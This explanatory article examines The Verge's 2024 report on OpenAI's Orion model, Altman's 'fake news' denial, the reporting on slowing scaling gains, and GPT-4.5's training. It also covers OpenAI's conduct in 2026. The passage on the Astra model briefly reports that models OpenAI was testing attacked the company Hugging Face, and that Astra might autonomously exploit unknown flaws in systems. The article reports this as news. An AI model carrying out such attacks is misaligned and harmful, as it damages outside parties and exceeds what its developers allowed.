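# The Verge's October 2024 report on OpenAI's Orion model and Sam Altman's "fake news" reply

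## What The Verge reported about Orion in October 2024

On 24 October 2024, The Verge reported in *OpenAI plans to release its next big AI model by December* that OpenAI would soon launch a model code-named Orion. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the report "fake news", and a company spokesperson then said OpenAI had no plan to release a model code-named Orion that year. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 on 27 February 2025 (Kahn, *OpenAI launches long-awaited GPT-4.5*, 2025).

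### GPT-4 and the wait for its successor

Orion is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. OpenAI trains such a model in two phases. In pre-training, the long first phase, the model learns to predict text from a very large body of data. It then has a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably follow instructions, so in post-training OpenAI's staff tune it with human feedback and other methods.

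OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023. Its two main releases since then had built on GPT-4 without replacing it. *Codename Orion*, an article on the German news site Heise, described GPT-4o, from May 2024, as an optimised version of GPT-4 and o1, from September 2024, as a specific extension of it. GPT-4o was faster and cheaper than GPT-4. The o1 model, which OpenAI first offered as o1-preview, was a reasoning model, meaning OpenAI had trained it to work through a problem in written steps before answering. These steps help with mathematics and programming but make each answer slower and more expensive. Orion was an older type of model without this kind of reasoning, and in February 2025 Altman described it as OpenAI's last such model, according to Fortune (2025).

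By October 2024, people had waited nineteen months for a true successor to GPT-4, which most of them expected to be called GPT-5. Rumours began almost as soon as GPT-4 came out, and the expected release date kept moving, as Digital Trends noted in *OpenAI could release its next-generation model by December*. Altman at first played the rumours down. In November 2023 he told journalists that OpenAI still had a lot to figure out before it could make a GPT-5, a remark OODA Loop repeated the following September in *OpenAI’s lead Japan exec teases ‘GPT Next’*.

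In May 2024, OpenAI (2024) announced that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model", meaning a model at or near the most capable level of its time. Altman said that GPT-5 would be "a lot smarter" than GPT-4. The Decoder's *OpenAI says "GPT Next" timelines shared by OpenAI officials are just placeholders* (2024) reported that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, showed developers a chart with a much more powerful OpenAI model arriving by the end of 2024. At the VivaTech conference in Paris, Romain Huet, OpenAI's head of developer experience, showed a slide that included "GPT-Next", which Tom's Guide covered in *Is OpenAI scrapping GPT-5?*. Anyone who had followed these public statements could have guessed, without an inside source, that a big release would come before the new year.

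### What was already public about Orion

The code name came from reporting by The Information, a subscription technology news site. In August 2024 its reporter Stephanie Palazzolo wrote that OpenAI had shown a system called Strawberry to American national security officials and was using it to develop Orion. Strawberry, which OpenAI's researchers had earlier called Q*, later became o1. According to the reporting, OpenAI used a large, slow version of Strawberry to produce training data for Orion and was shrinking a second version for use in ChatGPT.

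Synthetic data is data that one AI model produces to train another. Developers want it because good human-written text is limited, and because a strong reasoning model can write out solutions that few people have posted online. In a common method, a developer runs the first model on many problems with known answers, discards the attempts that reach a wrong answer, and trains the second model on the rest. The Decoder, summarizing The Information's reporting, wrote that Orion was meant to outperform GPT-4 and might make fewer errors thanks to Strawberry's data.

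The Verge reported in October 2024 that an OpenAI executive had teased Orion as potentially up to 100 times more powerful than GPT-4. This is the best-known figure about Orion and also the least well supported. The report did not name the executive, but the remark matches one that Tadao Nagasaki made in early September 2024 at the KDDI Summit, a business conference in Japan. OpenAI had made Nagasaki president of its new Japanese arm that spring. *OpenAI clarifies GPT Next confusion* (Demirkaya, 2024) reproduced a post with his words in Japanese, as the news outlet ITmedia had reported them. He said, roughly, that an AI model called "GPT Next" would appear at some point and, going by past results, would evolve by close to 100 times. He did not specify what the figure measured or mention Orion.

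Others supplied the unit for him:

- The Decoder took the figure to mean performance.
- DailyAI's *OpenAI Japan CEO talks about “GPT Next”* (2024) put "processing power" in its summary, then conceded in the text that it was nearly impossible to tell what Nagasaki was quantifying.
- A post on X that TechBriefly (2024) embedded had "computational volume". The same post announced a gain of three orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 1,000, just before giving the factor as 100.

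Computing power is probably the best guess for what "100 times" measures. "Going by past results" sounds like an extrapolation from earlier generations of GPT, and the computing power used in training had grown by factors of that size. If so, the number describes what goes into a model and doesn't imply that the model is 100 times better at anything. Researchers have measured how prediction error falls as training gets bigger, in regularities known as scaling laws, and found that 100 times the computing power reduces error only modestly.

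Within days of the talk, an OpenAI spokesperson played down the remark, telling Mashable that "GPT Next" was a figurative placeholder and that the graph on Nagasaki's slide was illustrative, according to a copy of the story in Creative Collaboration's *OpenAI clarifies* (2024). The Decoder doubted this, given that Microsoft and OpenAI staff had been showing similar timelines since May, and the slide did put "GPT Next" under 2024. Seven weeks later, The Verge's sentence about the executive included neither the missing unit nor the spokesperson's correction. Shilov then put the claim in a Tom's Hardware headline, telling readers of *OpenAI will reportedly unleash next-gen Orion AI model this December* to expect a model "100X more potent than GPT-4".

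On 14 September 2024, within days of the release of o1-preview, Altman posted on X that he loved being home in the Midwest and was "excited for the winter constellations to rise soon" (full text in Dataconomy, 2024). Orion is a winter constellation, most visible from November to February, and the code name had been public for weeks. The post clearly hints at Orion, but it is weak evidence of a release date, because Altman enjoys teasing his followers and could have written it with no date in mind. The Verge's reporters also asked o1-preview what the post was hiding. They got the answer "Orion", along with a false claim that the letters of the post could be rearranged to spell the word. When Shilov tried the same thing, he got "It Begins" as the hidden phrase.

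### The article, claim by claim

Kylie Robison and Tom Warren co-wrote the Orion story. Altman aimed his reply at Robison, who had shared the article on X, and The Decoder's *OpenAI confirms its potential GPT-4 successor won't launch this year* (2024) credited the story to her alone. VentureBeat named both reporters in a report that survives as Kowatek's *OpenAI CEO calls GPT-5 Orion report ‘fake news out of control’*, and a colleague of theirs did the same a day later in The Verge's *Google plans to announce its next Gemini model soon* (2024). Warren, who covers Microsoft, also published a companion piece on the day of the Orion story, *Microsoft prepares for OpenAI’s next model as their relationship strains* (2024), in which he described the scoop as something "we" had revealed.

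The claims in the main article had very different kinds of backing.

| Claim | Source given in the article | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI plans to launch Orion by December | "The Verge has learned"; no source described | The Verge's own reporting |
| Companies that work closely with OpenAI get access first, with no wide release through ChatGPT at the start | A source familiar with the plan | Own reporting |
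| Microsoft engineers are preparing to host Orion on Azure as early as November | Another source | Own reporting |
| People inside OpenAI see Orion as GPT-4's successor; its public name is unclear | None | Apparently own reporting, close to The Information's in August |
| OpenAI researchers held a happy hour in September to mark the end of training | A source familiar with the matter | Own reporting |
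| Orion is potentially up to 100 times more powerful than GPT-4 | An OpenAI executive, not named | Relayed |
| OpenAI used o1 to make synthetic data for Orion | Earlier press reports | Relayed |
| Altman's post about constellations hinted at Orion | The post itself | The Verge's interpretation |

The December launch date in the headline has the vaguest attribution of anything the reporters found out themselves. It is also imprecise. The article's summary put the launch around ChatGPT's second anniversary on 30 November, Warren's companion piece gave the end of the year, and the newsletter a day later gave December. A launch on 20 December would have fitted the last two but missed the anniversary by almost three weeks.

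The claim about access is more specific, so it is easier to check against later events. OpenAI had released GPT-4o and o1 directly in ChatGPT, but the source said OpenAI would first give Orion to selected companies, which would build their own products and features on it. VentureBeat inferred that OpenAI might at first offer Orion only through its API, which lets other companies' software send requests to a model.

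Warren's companion piece gives more detail on the Azure claim. Azure is Microsoft's cloud computing business, and under the two companies' contract it ran all of OpenAI's workloads. A source he described as familiar with Microsoft's AI plans told him that engineers had been preparing to host Orion "in recent weeks". Warren also understood that OpenAI had asked for more servers with Nvidia's H100 chips, which are better at training and running models than the A100s it had mostly used until then. Most of the engineers on the project had not heard the exact details of OpenAI's plans, because the companies wanted to keep the model secret.

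That last detail limits what the claim can show. Somebody close to the project at Microsoft could see servers being prepared and not know when OpenAI meant to launch. Because OpenAI ran everything on Azure, it would have needed servers there for internal testing or a small trial with partners, just as it would for a public release. The Azure preparations make it more likely that Orion was getting close, but they do much less to corroborate the December date.

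The Verge's source said that researchers held a happy hour to celebrate the end of training, but did not specify which phase of training had ended. If OpenAI's May announcement was about Orion, which the company did not confirm at the time, about four months had passed, a plausible length for a large pre-training run. Post-training and safety testing would still have remained. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022 and launched about seven months later, in March 2023. At that pace, a model that finished training in September 2024 would launch in spring 2025. A December launch would have required OpenAI to move more than twice as fast.

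"As always, the release plan is subject to change and could slip," the reporters wrote. Strictly read, the article describes a plan that existed in October, so a later launch would not by itself show that the plan had been invented. The caveat also makes the central claim very hard to refute from outside, because only someone who had seen OpenAI's internal schedule could say whether December had ever been on it.

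### An awkward autumn for OpenAI

Investors and rivals had special reason to care about a story on OpenAI's next flagship model. At the start of October, OpenAI had closed a $6.6 billion funding round at a valuation of $157 billion, and it was trying to change from nonprofit control to a for-profit company. A week before the round closed, three of its senior technical people had announced that they were leaving: Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, Bob McGrew, the chief research officer, and Barret Zoph, who led post-training. Murati was one of the executives who had promoted the next generation of models, promising PhD-level ability within eighteen months. The Verge's newsletter reported that Google was aiming to release its next major model, Gemini 2.0, in December. In the same week as the Orion report, Anthropic released a version of its Claude model that could operate a computer.

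Relations with Microsoft were also strained. Microsoft had put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019 and in return sold products that ran on OpenAI's models. Warren, citing The New York Times, wrote that OpenAI had been complaining of too little computing power and wanted to renegotiate the contract. His sources said the release of GPT-4o had surprised some people at Microsoft because it undercut AI services that Microsoft was charging for on Azure, including speech and translation. Given this friction, people at either company might have had their own reasons to talk to a reporter about Orion, but Warren's article doesn't include them.

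Before publication, both OpenAI and Microsoft declined to comment. Altman's silence lasted about two hours after the story went up.

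## How Altman and OpenAI answered, and what the answers denied

### Two posts and a statement

Altman replied on X to Robison's post sharing the article. His whole message was "fake news out of control". In a second post he wrote "dw" (don't worry), "plenty of great stuff coming your way", and added, "just offends me how media is willing to print random fantasy". Neowin's *Sam Altman slams "fake news" about OpenAI's next big model* (2024) reproduced both posts.

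OpenAI's press office was more precise than Altman. *Anticipated ‘Orion’ AI Model Not Coming This Year, Says OpenAI* (iPhone in Canada, 2024) quoted a statement that a spokesperson had emailed to the technology news site TechCrunch by 25 October: "We don't have plans to release a model code-named Orion this year ..." The Verge received the same answer and added it to its article, but left the December date in the headline. The Decoder added the answer to its own story on 26 October.

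### What the words rule out

Altman's posts alone rule out almost nothing specific. VentureBeat's reporter noticed this within a day, pointing out, in the copy of the story on Kowatek, that Altman had not written "No" or "this is false" or said which part of a detailed article was wrong. He could have meant that OpenAI was not working on a model called Orion at all, but that would have contradicted The Information's earlier reporting, which OpenAI had never directly denied as far as the reporter knew. He could also have meant only that OpenAI did not plan to release the model that year. The reporter, who thought The Verge's article was great, called the reply a "quasi-denial".

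Read literally, "random fantasy" accuses Robison and Warren, or their sources, of making the story up, which is a stronger claim than saying they had the date wrong. The accusation did not hold up for long. The spokesperson used the code name without disputing that the model existed, and the following February Altman identified GPT-4.5 as Orion, as Fortune reported.

The spokesperson's denial covers much less ground. It is about releasing one model in what remained of 2024. The spokesperson did not dispute the server preparations at Microsoft, the researchers' happy hour or the use of o1 to produce training data. The tense matters too. "We don't have plans" describes the situation on the day of the email, and The Verge's sources may have last seen a schedule some weeks before. At least three histories are compatible with the statement:

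- OpenAI never planned to release Orion in 2024, and The Verge's sources were mistaken or guessing.
- OpenAI had such a plan and dropped it before the spokesperson wrote.
- OpenAI still meant to let some outsiders use the model before the new year, but did not count this as releasing Orion, because access would be private or because the product would have a different name.

Reading the denial as leaving room for a private or renamed launch sounds legalistic, but it is hard to dismiss entirely because The Verge had described just such a restricted start. OpenAI also doesn't normally sell models under their code names, so "a model code-named Orion" is a slightly odd way to describe a product. Still, a spokesperson who knew that partner companies would be using Orion by December would have been taking a foolish risk, because partners talk and the denial would have looked dishonest within weeks.

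Later that autumn, Bloomberg reported that Orion had fallen short of OpenAI's hopes and would probably not appear until early 2025, which fits better with a dropped plan. Disappointing results are a common reason to move a launch date. If that happened here, The Verge's sources could have been sincere and the spokesperson truthful. Windows Central's *Sam Altman says reports of OpenAI's next frontier model are "fake news"* (2024) suggested at the time that the denial did not necessarily mean the report was wrong, and that the disagreement could be about timing.

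It is also possible that OpenAI never planned a 2024 release. Someone who saw Microsoft preparing servers for November could have inferred a launch that nobody at OpenAI had approved. A plan that was dropped or slipping seems most likely, though not by a wide margin, and nobody has published the internal schedule that would settle the question.

### What OpenAI could fairly object to

A company can object to a wrong release date without having to give the right one. If OpenAI had answered "early next year", Google, which was preparing its own model for December, would have known how long it had before it faced competition from Orion. Business customers might have put off buying GPT-4o or o1. A company also has a practical reason not to comment on unreleased products at all. If it denies every false date and declines to comment on the true ones, reporters soon learn to treat "no comment" as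 confirmation.

These are good reasons for OpenAI to decline to comment before publication and for a spokesperson to correct only the date afterwards, but they don't justify calling the report "fake news". OpenAI could have warned The Verge against the December date before the article appeared, but didn't. Altman then publicly accused the media of printing fantasy, in terms that The Decoder considered unusually harsh for him. He had helped to start the speculation less than six weeks earlier with his post about winter constellations.

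### How he and others answered similar reports

Altman had responded differently to very similar reports in May 2024. Reuters and Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was building a search engine, and according to Neowin, Reuters added that the company would unveil it on Monday 13 May at 10 a.m. Pacific time. On the Friday before, Altman posted that the event would be "not gpt-5, not a search engine" but some new work that felt like magic to him. The post had an immediate effect on shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, which recovered from earlier losses and reached their high for the session, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to Announce ChatGPT Product Updates Via Livestream Monday* (2024).

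That denial was useful because Altman named two products and tied them to an event only three days away, so anyone could soon check it. He was right, as OpenAI presented GPT-4o that Monday. But Reuters was wrong only about the date. OpenAI began testing a search prototype in July and launched search inside ChatGPT on 31 October. The Verge would be in roughly the same position if OpenAI dropped a plan to release Orion by December or never had one. In May, Altman corrected the date without attacking anyone.

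On the day OpenAI launched search, a week after the Orion report, Altman and three colleagues answered questions on Reddit. A user asked when GPT-5 or its equivalent would come out. NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says new AI model is taking a while* (2024) quoted Altman as promising good releases before the new year but "nothing that we are going to call GPT-5". A user's summary on OpenAI's forum, *Reddit AMA with Sam Altman, Kevin Weil, Srinivas Narayanan, and Mark Chen* (2024), described the company's focus as improving o1 and its successors.

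The press took this to mean that OpenAI's next big model would not arrive in 2024, but Altman had ruled out only a release called GPT-5. OpenAI eventually called Orion GPT-4.5, so he could have launched it that December and kept his word. The spokesperson's statement about the code name mostly rules out that possibility, and the two answers together are better evidence against a planned 2024 launch than either is alone. Altman also wrote that releases were slow because OpenAI's models had become so complex that "we can't ship as many things in parallel as we'd like to", and because the company faced "hard decisions" over how to divide its computing power. He was describing the whole product line, but these reasons would explain a postponed Orion quite well.

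Two weeks or so later, Bloomberg asked three companies about its report that new models were falling short, which NDTV republished. None of the three disputed the findings in its reply:

| Company | Answer to Bloomberg, November 2024 |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | "Pleased with the progress we're seeing on Gemini"; more to come "when we're ready" |
| Anthropic | Declined to comment, but pointed to a five-hour podcast with its chief executive, Dario Amodei |
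| OpenAI | Declined to comment |

Anthropic was also evasive about a release date. Its website had promised a model called Claude 3.5 Opus "later this year", but by October the wording was gone. A spokesperson said the company had made a marketing decision to show only models that were available and benchmarked. On the podcast, Amodei said Anthropic still planned to release the model, but he repeatedly declined to say when. So evasiveness about schedules was normal in the industry that autumn, but calling reporters liars was unusual, at least in these exchanges. OpenAI refused to comment on a far more damaging story about Orion, which makes Altman's outburst at The Verge look more like a moment of temper than a policy.

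Altman used almost the same phrase again on 20 January 2025, when he posted, "Twitter hype is out of control again," and added, "We are not gonna deploy AGI next month, nor have we built it." AGI, artificial general intelligence, is a loosely defined term for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*, traced the rumours partly to teasing posts by OpenAI employees. Altman himself had written that month that the company was confident it knew how to build AGI, so he was again damping down speculation that he and his staff had fed. But this time he made two claims that could turn out to be false, and he was responding to online rumour in general rather than to a particular reporter.

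### How far to trust Altman's word

The credibility of an unexplained denial depends partly on who makes it. OpenAI's board had fired Altman in November 2023 over concerns about his honesty, and he was back in under five days. *Sam Altman May Control Our Future* (Farrow and Marantz, 2026), a New Yorker profile published in April 2026, described memos that Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had compiled for the board. One memo listed "Lying" first among Altman's alleged patterns of behaviour, in a list that opened the document.

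Most of the allegations concern what Altman told colleagues in private, but at least one involves a public promise. In 2023 OpenAI announced that a new team working on controlling superhuman AI would get 20% of the computing power the company had secured. Four people who worked on or closely with the team told Farrow and Marantz that it received between 1% and 2%, according to extracts in *OpenAI #16*, a post by the blogger thezvi. Researchers believed the company was keeping its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

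Altman told Farrow and Marantz that he had been "too much of a conflict avoider", particularly in his earlier years. Farrow later discussed the profile on the podcast of The Verge, whose report Altman had called fantasy. In *Ronan Farrow on Sam Altman’s ‘unconstrained’ relationship with the truth*, he talked about Altman's "casual assurances", such as a claim that every director who joined after Altman's return had been briefed on the investigation into his firing. A person with direct knowledge called that a lie, though Farrow said Altman might have been misinformed.

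None of this settles what OpenAI was planning in October 2024. The profile found no conclusive proof in the memos, and some of the harshest witnesses had fallen out with Altman or gone to work for competitors. Still, the profile is a reason not to treat "fake news" as strong evidence by itself. Altman's explanation doesn't help much with Orion either, because someone who avoids conflict by telling people what they want to hear would not obviously insult a journalist in front of millions of followers.

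### OpenAI's practice in 2026

On 2 April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily three-hour live talk show with a small but influential following in Silicon Valley. Fidji Simo, who ran OpenAI's applications business, told staff in *OpenAI acquires TBPN* (2026) that "the standard communications playbook just doesn't apply to us". She promised that the show would choose its own guests and make its own editorial decisions. The show would report to Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, who had helped run the campaign to reinstate Altman in 2023.

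The contract terms that thezvi quoted bar OpenAI from influencing which guests the show books or what it covers. Altman, in a post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI acquires tech talk show TBPN* (2026), said he didn't expect the hosts to "go any easier on us". Margaret O'Mara, a historian of technology, told NPR, in Michigan Public's *Why OpenAI bought 'SportsCenter for Silicon Valley'* (2026), that OpenAI seemed to be trying to control the conversation among industry insiders, and that listeners may discount a show they come to see as a company mouthpiece. OpenAI now owns a show where its executives could answer a story like the Orion report at length on the day it breaks, though owning it doesn't make them any more likely to give a release date.

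A better comparison with Orion is Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026 as GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August, before the release, OpenAI gave Axios an exclusive about the model. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company was slowing development because it could not rule out that Astra had "critical" hacking abilities. Under OpenAI's safety rules, "critical" could mean finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

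OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published the same day, dated this conclusion to the night before. The company wrote that it was disclosing the finding to be transparent with the public and security researchers. At a briefing on 1 September, a spokesperson acknowledged that Astra was late. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features*, quoted a statement that the release had been "delayed a certain number of weeks". OpenAI had paused its work after a July incident in which models it was testing attacked the AI company Hugging Face, and had then taken extra time over safety.

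Before Astra's release, OpenAI confirmed the model's name, its delay and the reason for the delay. It had confirmed none of these for Orion in October 2024. OpenAI had more to gain from candour this time. Saying that Astra was delayed because its abilities were dangerous also advertised those abilities, whereas a delay caused by weak results would have embarrassed the company just after a funding round. OpenAI still did not give the release date in advance. On 1 September the spokesperson would say only that Astra was coming "soon", and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release two days later.

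### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and requires some disclosure from developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Before or when they deploy a new model, these developers must publish a report that gives its release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses and any general restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and describe the role outside evaluators played.

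That list includes the release date only for a model that is already being released. A developer does not have to publish a planned date, confirm a code name or correct a news report. The Act forbids "materially false or misleading" statements only about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it or, for the larger companies, about whether they follow their published safety frameworks. A false denial of a launch date would normally fall outside that ban.

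SB 53 would have affected a quiet launch. Under the Act, a developer deploys a model by making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. The partner-first release that The Verge described, with companies building their own products on Orion, would probably count as deployment. If Orion's training was large enough for the Act to apply, OpenAI would have had to publish a report by the day those partners got access, but it could have kept the plan secret until then.

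## Why Orion was late: the reports of slowing gains

In the eight weeks after The Verge's story, three news organisations published investigations of Orion's development. All three relied on unnamed sources, and the public could not test the model to check their claims. The three reports agree that Orion was better than anything OpenAI was selling, but by less than the company had hoped.

### Three investigations

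The Information published the first report, *OpenAI Shifts Strategy as Rate of ‘GPT’ AI Improvements Slows*, on 9 November 2024. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reportedly developing new strategies to deal with AI improvement slowdown* (2024), The Information reported that OpenAI employees who had tested Orion found that it outperformed the company's existing models, but that the improvement was smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. In some areas, such as coding, it might not be reliably better. OpenAI had set up a "foundations team" to work out how to keep improving its models as new training data ran short.

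The Decoder's *OpenAI's new "Orion" model reportedly shows small gains over GPT-4* reported that language models seemed to have hit a ceiling and that Orion "barely outperforms GPT-4". This went further than the testers' complaint as TechCrunch relayed it, which was that the improvement was smaller than the previous one.

Bloomberg's report of 13 November, which NDTV republished, is the easiest of the three to assess because it gives the number of sources for most of its claims about Orion.

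| Claim in Bloomberg's report | Sources |
|---|---|
| Orion missed OpenAI's performance target; as of late summer it fell short on coding questions outside its training | Two people |
| Orion was so far a smaller step up than GPT-4 had been from GPT-3.5 | Two people |
| Too little coding data was part of the reason for the weak coding | Two people |
| Orion was still not good enough to release, and would probably not come out until early 2025 | One person |

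The forecast most relevant to The Verge's December date came from a single source, who turned out to be right. Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI had finished an initial round of training in September, which fits the happy hour in The Verge's account. If the testers tried Orion in late summer, they were probably using a model that had not finished its first round of training, let alone post-training, so its poor coding answers are weak evidence about the finished product. The overall judgement that Orion was a smaller step than GPT-4 had been deserves more weight, because it was still current in November.

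Three people told Bloomberg that Google's next version of Gemini was also falling short of internal expectations, and two described trouble at Anthropic with Claude 3.5 Opus. One of the two said the model beat its predecessor in Anthropic's tests, but by less than it should have, given its size and its cost to build and run. Bad management or bad luck could explain trouble at OpenAI alone, but trouble at three companies at once makes a shared cause, such as a shortage of good training data, more likely.

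On 20 December, The Wall Street Journal published Seetharaman's (2024) *The Next Great Leap in AI Is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, which put the estimated cost of a large training run at about half a billion dollars. According to extracts in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Next Big AI Effort GPT-5 is Behind Schedule and Crazy Expensive*, OpenAI had carried out at least two large runs for Orion, each taking months. At that price, two runs would have cost about $1 billion, or 15% of the money OpenAI had just raised.

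People with knowledge of the matter also told the Journal that Microsoft had expected the new model around mid-2024. Orion was therefore already later than Microsoft had expected when The Verge reported a planned launch by December. This makes it more believable that OpenAI once had a December target, since a project that misses one date is usually given another, but it doesn't show that OpenAI ever adopted that target.

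### What a scaling law predicts

A "smaller step" is a bad sign only if OpenAI had reason to expect a bigger one. The company based its expectations on scaling laws, which predict a quantity called loss.

Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen before. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains it with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". Repeating this for every token (a word or piece of a word) in a test text and averaging the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities gives the loss. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Researchers also call this number cross-entropy or log-perplexity.

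The usual form of a scaling law for computing power is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to measurements on smaller models. E is the loss that no amount of training removes, because nobody could predict every next word of a text. The rest, L − E, is the reducible loss, and it is proportional to C^(−α).

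In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues measured an exponent α of about 0.05. They fitted a curve with no floor, so the whole loss shrinks as computing power grows. Ten times the computing power multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, a reduction of about 11%. The last column below applies this to a model that starts with a loss of 2.

| Computing power | Loss, compared with the start | Reduction | Typical probability given to the correct token |
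|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | 1.00 | – | 13.5% |
| 10× | 0.89 | 11% | 16.8% |
| 100× | 0.79 | 21% | 20.4% |
| 1,000× | 0.71 | 29% | 24.3% |

With this exponent, halving the loss would take about a million times the computing power. Diminishing returns are therefore part of the law. Even if it holds perfectly, each further 11% reduction in loss takes ten times as much computing power. The law is also not guaranteed to keep holding. Anthropic's Dario Amodei, a co-author of the 2020 paper, said on the podcast that Bloomberg quoted that scaling laws are "not laws of the universe" but "empirical regularities".

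OpenAI's version numbers roughly follow these steps. One of its engineers later said that the company treated each whole number in the GPT series as a hundredfold increase, so a half number means about a tenfold increase. The jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was a whole number. If Orion was half a number, the employees who told The Information that it was a smaller step were comparing a tenfold increase with a hundredfold one, and the law predicts roughly the difference they noticed.

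Bloomberg's comparison is harder to explain away, because the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was also half a version number. It conflicts with OpenAI's position at the release, which The Decoder reported, that GPT-4.5 had improved on standard tests about as much as GPT-4 had over GPT-3.5. Bloomberg's sources spoke three months earlier, while post-training was still under way, which may explain some of the difference between the two accounts.

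A model can disappoint its users even if its loss is exactly what the curve predicted. Loss is an average over every token in a text, including the easy ones, while a programmer cares whether the program runs. Researchers can forecast loss much more reliably than performance on a particular task, and nobody has a formula for how many more bugs a model will fix if its loss is 11% lower.

Orion also faced stronger competition by early 2025. Users were comparing it with GPT-4o, o1 and Anthropic's latest Claude, which had benefited from two years of better post-training, rather than with the GPT-4 of March 2023. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites figures that OpenAI published much later. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same pre-training loss, but they scored 127 and 149 on a scale of overall capability, a difference large enough for users to notice.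 Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a form of post-training in which the developer rewards a model for good answers.

### The critics and Mark Chen's reply

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized the idea that bigger language models will lead to general intelligence, saw the delay as a vindication. In *OpenAI's efforts at pure scaling have hit a wall*, he based his argument on OpenAI's failure to launch GPT-5, even though it had billions of dollars and its competitors were trying to build the same thing. By his reckoning, OpenAI had presumably been working on the model since August 2022, when Altman first showed GPT-4 to Bill Gates. The Journal had also described mounting bills and inadequate results.

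Marcus was right that the absence needed explaining, but a missing product is poor evidence about a scaling law. OpenAI could have failed to train the model it wanted, or used its computing power elsewhere, even if the law still held. Fortune was just as definite in February 2025, writing that ever-larger pre-training "had reached the top of the curve". It also had firmer reporting from two former employees, who said OpenAI had first meant Orion to be GPT-5.

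Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, gave the company's most direct answer on 27 February 2025, a few hours before GPT-4.5's release. Kantrowitz (2025), in *GPT 4.5 Is Now Live and Scaling Isn’t Dead*, asked him whether the returns from adding computing power and data had begun to diminish. "No, we are seeing the same returns," Chen said. He said that OpenAI projects a new model's performance from all its earlier models, and that GPT-4.5 was the point "at that next order of magnitude". By this he meant the combined effect of more computing power and more efficient training.

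Kantrowitz also raised the reports that OpenAI had started and stopped the training more than once. Chen did not deny them. He said that all of the company's foundation models are experiments, and that its researchers often stop a run, work out what is going on and restart it, as they had with GPT-4 and the o-series reasoning models. He and the Journal's sources may therefore agree about what happened and disagree only about whether it was unusual. An outsider can't settle that without knowing how often the earlier runs stopped and for how long.

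Chen was promoting a product on its launch day and gave no figures for loss, so his word alone is weak evidence. "The same returns" also means only that the model matched OpenAI's projection for its size, not that it met the company's original goal. If Orion was supposed to be GPT-5, it could have matched that projection, as Chen said, and still missed its target, as Bloomberg's sources said.

He also attributed the long wait to OpenAI being "really largely focused" on developing reasoning models, and he thought GPT-5 might combine the two approaches. This explanation is convenient because it presents the delay as a choice. But it fits Altman's remarks on Reddit about hard decisions over computing power, and OpenAI had released o1 in the meantime.

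### How OpenAI trained it

In April 2025, OpenAI published a talk, *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, in which some of the engineers described the work. Their account is less dramatic than the newspaper stories, but it explains the delay better. Geeky Gadgets, a technology site, summarised the project as two years of work, which would mean it began soon after GPT-4's release.

Scale caused many of the problems. Lockwood's *GPT 4.5* collects passages from the talk. In one, Amin Tootoonchian, OpenAI's chief system architect, said the company could not have trained the model with the software and systems it had used for GPT-4. OpenAI needed more chips than it had in any one cluster, a large group of chips with very fast connections between them. Chips have to keep combining their results during training, so spreading a run over several clusters means moving a lot of data across slower connections, and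 there is more equipment that can fail. Tootoonchian described GPT-4.5 as "at the edge of what we could keep up with".

The team carried out several very large trial runs to reduce the risk, but it had not solved every problem when the main run began. Early on, the team's status tracker showed an estimate of two years to finish training. The engineers fixed a few of the worst problems while the run continued, training sped up considerably, and the estimate fell to a manageable length.

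One fault was a bug in PyTorch, a standard software library, in the function that sums a list of numbers. OpenAI wrote most of its own low-level code for the chips, but its software fell back on PyTorch in a few unusual cases. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* reported that the bug took extensive work to find. It appeared only once in every hundred or thousand steps, so the team could easily have dismissed it as a random hardware failure. Engineers also see many false alarms on a run of this size. One estimated that when something looked really bad, it turned out to be fine about half the time.

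The engineers also confirmed part of what the investigations had reported about data. They said computing power had been the main limit on OpenAI's models up to GPT-4, but with GPT-4.5, data had become the limit for some kinds of material. According to Weights & Biases, they estimated that language models need about 100,000 times as much data as people do to learn the same things, and they expected to improve on this through many small gains, "10% here 20% there". One of them thought it would be foolish to predict a wall. But a developer that runs short of data can't get the gains the scaling law predicts just by buying more chips, because the law assumes that data grows along with computing power.

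Most of the delay probably came before September 2024. OpenAI released Orion about five months after the initial round of training ended, compared with seven for GPT-4, so the last stage was fairly quick. Weak results may well have ruled out a December launch, as Bloomberg's source implied, but slow, fault-prone training runs better explain why a model that Microsoft expected in mid-2024 was still in training at the end of the summer.

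### Pre-training after Orion

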